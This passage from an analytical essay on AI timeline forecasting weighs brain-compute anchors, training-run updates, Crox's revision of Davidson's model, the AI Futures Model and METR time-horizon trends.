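The verdict also depends on which forecasts are counted. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) compared estimates of the brain's processing power with hardware trends and argued that superhuman AI would arrive by about 2033. The AI Futures Project doesn't list his forecast, which would strengthen its case if such AI arrives soon. Moravec's earlier estimates would weaken it. At the end of the 1970s, he thought a supercomputer could match the brain in about 20 years if people worked as hard at it as the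 weapons laboratories did. His figure for the brain was then 10¹², and he later raised it a hundredfold.

Even a correct date would be weak evidence for the brain figure. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 machine to have the brain's power by the early 2020s. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, developers will have trained it on hardware costing billions of dollars, and $1,000 will probably still not buy 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Legg wrote in 2009 that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He based much of his optimism on progress in neuroscience, so if his forecast came true, it wouldn't do much to support forecasting from compute.

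The record does support the more general claim that compute matters. In the 1970s Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, held that existing computers were powerful enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec thought the computers were about a million times too slow, and in 1998 he argued that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster hardware. In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether it would then make sense to give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. Developers have since concentrated enormous computing power on a few models, and AI has improved greatly. This is good evidence for the general claim, but it doesn't show whether a brain performs 10¹³ or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

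Cotra's forecast has the same problem. Astral Codex Ten suggests that her weighted average of anchors may have come close to the true requirement, either because the method works or by luck, but says it is too early to tell.

### Updating on training runs

Training runs can provide evidence about the forecast before 2029. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a single run was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. That is 500 times Cotra's unadjusted lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP. If developers knew how to build a machine that learns as efficiently as a child, a run of this size would have been far more than enough to train it.

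To see how much a forecaster should learn from this, suppose that the requirement could be anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP and that each order of magnitude (OOM) is equally likely. The range covers 16 OOMs, so each has a probability of 6.25%. If a run of size F doesn't produce human-level AI, the forecaster rules out everything below it:

**probability ruled out = (log₁₀ F − 24) ÷ 16**

For Grok 4, log₁₀ F is 26.7, and the run rules out 2.7 ÷ 16, or 17%. If the requirement assumes 2020 algorithms, five years of threefold gains raise the run to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP, which rules out 5.1 ÷ 16, or 32%. The forecaster spreads the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the range:

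| | Before the run | Raw compute | With algorithmic gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability ruled out | – | 17% | 32% |
| Median requirement | 10³² | 10³³·³ | 10³⁴·⁵ |
| Chance that the next OOM is enough | 6.25% | 7.5% | 9.2% |

The failure raises the median requirement but also raises the chance of success at each remaining OOM. At the measured growth of about one OOM a year, the last column implies roughly a 9% chance of success in the following year. This pattern comes from the assumed upper limit of 10⁴⁰. A forecaster with no firm upper limit could reasonably take repeated failures as a sign that something other than compute is missing.

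Cotra's distribution changes less because she already gave low requirements little weight. The run is above her adjusted median for the lifetime anchor, 10²⁸ FLOP, but she gives that anchor only 5% weight. Her short-horizon median of 10³¹ is about 80 times larger than the run. At 10.7-fold growth a year, developers would pass that median about two years after Grok 4, and the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ after a little over five years. Runs that large will be much stronger tests of her forecast.

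The update assumes that Grok 4 and its contemporaries fall short of the target. That seems safe if the target is AI with the economic impact of the Industrial Revolution, but much less safe if it is something like Legg's minimal AGI, because forecasters can disagree about which tasks most people typically do and how reliably a machine must do them. If a forecaster decides that a current system meets the standard, the requirement must instead be at or below that system's effective compute.

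It also assumes that the run was a fair test. Enough compute may not produce human-level AI if the developer uses unsuitable data or gives the model feedback only on short tasks. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that a sufficiently large run would succeed. The forecaster should then halve the 32% instead of removing it, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one:

**(0.32 × 0.5) ÷ (0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68) = 19%**

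The chance that the requirement is below 1.2 × 10²⁹ falls from 32% to 19%. A model trained last year could still prove transformative once companies learn to use it, so its lack of economic impact so far is weak evidence.

### Crox's revision of Davidson's model

A run that fails to reach human level may still have produced a system that can do some human work. John Crox used this information in his 2025 revision of Davidson's model. Davidson set the requirement for full automation at 10³⁶ FLOP, mainly from Cotra's anchors. Crox replaced it as follows:

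1. He put the effective compute of the best models of late 2024 at about 10²⁷ FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms.
2. He guessed that these models could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research.
3. He kept Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes about 6 OOMs. Models at 2.5% have already covered about 0.7 of these, which leaves 5.3.
4. Multiplying 10²⁷ by 10⁵·³ gives a requirement of about 2 × 10³² FLOP.

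The lower requirement alone moves full automation from about 2040 to 2032. Crox also replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch's faster ones, which alone give late 2034. The two changes together give late 2028. He then allowed for compute growth slowing as training runs become too expensive, and considered less favourable assumptions about current AI. His conservative scenario reaches full automation in about 2035 and his aggressive one in 2026, with an average of about 2030.

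The 2.5% figure has little data behind it. Crox cites tests from late 2024 in which two leading models did as well on AI research problems as human researchers who worked for about four hours. A good score on a four-hour problem isn't a measure of what share of a researcher's job the model could take over, and he accepts that the true share could be as low as 0.25% or as high as 15%.

The result isn't very sensitive to this guess. If current models could do only 1% of the tasks, the requirement would be about 5 × 10³² FLOP, which would delay the date by less than five months at 12-fold growth a year. The result is more sensitive to the size of the gap. Crox's conservative scenario widens the gap from 6 OOMs to 8 and lowers the share to 1%, which raises the requirement to 10³⁵ FLOP and would delay the date by two and a half years at the same growth rate.

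Crox also had to guess how much compute went into some of the models, partly from the prices their developers charge. But if he underestimated current models' compute by a factor of ten, he underestimated the requirement by the same factor, so the gap between them is still 5.3 OOMs.

Revising the brain's FLOP/s from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ doesn't change Crox's requirement. His forecast still uses some evidence from biology, because Davidson estimated the gap partly from differences in brain size. It also assumes that AI will automate research smoothly as effective compute grows. If the last few per cent of tasks need an ability that current systems lack entirely, such as learning continuously on the job, a count of the tasks they can already do will give too early a date.

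### The AI Futures Model and METR's time horizons

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model does not use the brain to set the requirement. It starts from tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI models a set of mostly software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do each one. An AI model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time on a stricter version.

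This is easy to confuse with Cotra's horizon length, which is how long a model acts during *training* before it gets useful feedback. A model can learn from short-horizon feedback and then carry out long tasks, as in Karnofsky's example of writing an essay one sentence at a time. Astral Codex Ten treats the two measures as comparable when it argues that METR's results rule out Cotra's short-horizon anchor, because models can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds and still aren't human-level. But that anchor is a claim about training compute, and the largest run in the calculation above is still well below its median.

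In the AI Futures Model, the first major milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The simplest version of the calculation extends METR's trend until it reaches the time horizon that such a system would need. The model then adds three complications:

- Growth in compute and staff may slow, which would bend the trend downwards.
- AI that helps with research may speed up progress and bend it upwards.
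- Each doubling of the time horizon may be easier than the last. A system that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so an exponential trend must eventually become too slow.

After the coding stage, the model estimates how quickly AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose and interpret experiments, because a company with unlimited coders would still have to decide what to test.

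Eli Lifland, who helped develop the model, gets a median of late 2030 with his own inputs. He moves it to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Although the model starts from measurements, his range is still very wide, with a 10% chance of a date before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of one after 2085.

Some of this uncertainty comes from the shape of the trend. With the inputs of Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the project, the Automated Coder arrives in about 2029 if each doubling gets easier and in 2034 if the time horizon grows exponentially. If the exponential trend keeps its faster pace since 2024, doubling about every four months, the date is 2030. Kokotajlo suspects that this pace came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from the results of their own attempts, and that companies can't keep expanding it so fast.

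The model's structure matters as much. The project's April 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicts December 2031. Lifland and his colleagues attribute about two of the five added years to a lower estimate of AI's effect on research before that point, partly because the old model ignored diminishing returns and had a programming error. Slower growth in compute and staff, a limit on experiments, and new estimates of the inputs add about a year each.

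In January 2026 the project corrected an error in the model, which slightly changed the predicted date for a superhuman coder and made the predicted takeoff a little slower. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that METR's horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, close to the faster pace Kokotajlo had considered the previous December.

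### Problems with measuring time horizons

Kokotajlo calls METR's trend the best single source of evidence but is nervous about relying on it so heavily. He believes the people who did the longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who did the shorter ones, which would distort comparisons between task lengths. The statistical method can also lower a model's time horizon when the model improves on some tasks. He doubts either problem makes much difference.

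METR also has to keep making longer tasks and paying skilled people to do them, and the cost rises with the length of the task. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up by 2027. The difficulty had arrived by May 2026, when METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that length. Without longer tasks, nobody can tell whether time horizons are still growing exponentially or have begun to grow faster, and Kokotajlo's date moves by five years depending on which is true.

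The time horizon an Automated Coder needs is also uncertain. Kokotajlo asks whether one month at 80% reliability would be enough, or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. Going from one month to 100 years is a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings. That takes 3.4 years at one doubling every four months, or six years at one every seven months, METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025. The uncertainty about the threshold is therefore about as large, in years, as the uncertainty about the brain, since a four-OOM revision of the brain figure moves Cotra's date by four to seven years at the measured growth rate.

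Kokotajlo would prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work, if researchers measured it every six months. That measure would be closer to what the model needs as an input, but nobody has collected the data for long enough. The project also considers a much simpler method, which is to extrapolate AI companies' revenue. At the end of 2025 they were earning about $20 billion a year, and revenue was growing about 4.1-fold a year. If that continued, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, in about six years. This is a weak basis for a date, because growth in every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off.

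These methods agree fairly well. The revenue trend gives the end of 2031, Crox's version of Davidson's model gives about 2030, and *GATE*, which still uses Cotra's anchors, gives 2034. But they aren't independent, because they all assume that AI companies will keep expanding quickly for several more years. If investment collapsed, all three dates would be too early.

### When to use the brain figure

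For events expected within a few years, a forecaster should rely mainly on measurements of AI systems. The AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. METR's series begins with models from 2019, so in 2026 the rule supports extrapolating it to about 2033. The trend's main advantage over the brain figure is that a forecaster can correct it whenever someone tests a new model, whereas AI progress reveals very little about how many FLOP/s a brain performs.

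If AI can already do a job, measuring the compute it uses is also a better way to estimate how many workers a stock of chips could replace. Suppose a programming task takes a person eight hours. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in that time. If a model completes the task to the same standard with 10¹⁸ FLOP, including failed attempts, the chips can do about 30 times as much work as the brain figure implies. A growth model should use the measured number for programming and keep the brain figure for jobs that no AI system can do yet.

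The brain figure is still informative for those jobs, because there is no partial success to extrapolate from. It can also be used to check a long projection. If a forecaster starts with Crox's 2 × 10³² FLOP and assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the requirement falls below the unadjusted lifetime anchor after about 17 years. Algorithms might become more efficient than human learning, but a forecast that depends on this should include an argument for it.

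The brain figure would become more important if present methods stopped improving. METR's trend would then be a poor guide, but the brain would still be evidence that a physical system can do the work. If compute grew more slowly, each order of magnitude of uncertainty about the brain would also add more years of uncertainty to the forecast. Forecasters who rely on measured trends for dates before about 2033 should therefore keep some weight on Cotra's medium- and long-horizon anchors for later dates. They can drop the unadjusted lifetime anchor now, unless they think developers had enough compute but didn't know how to use it.
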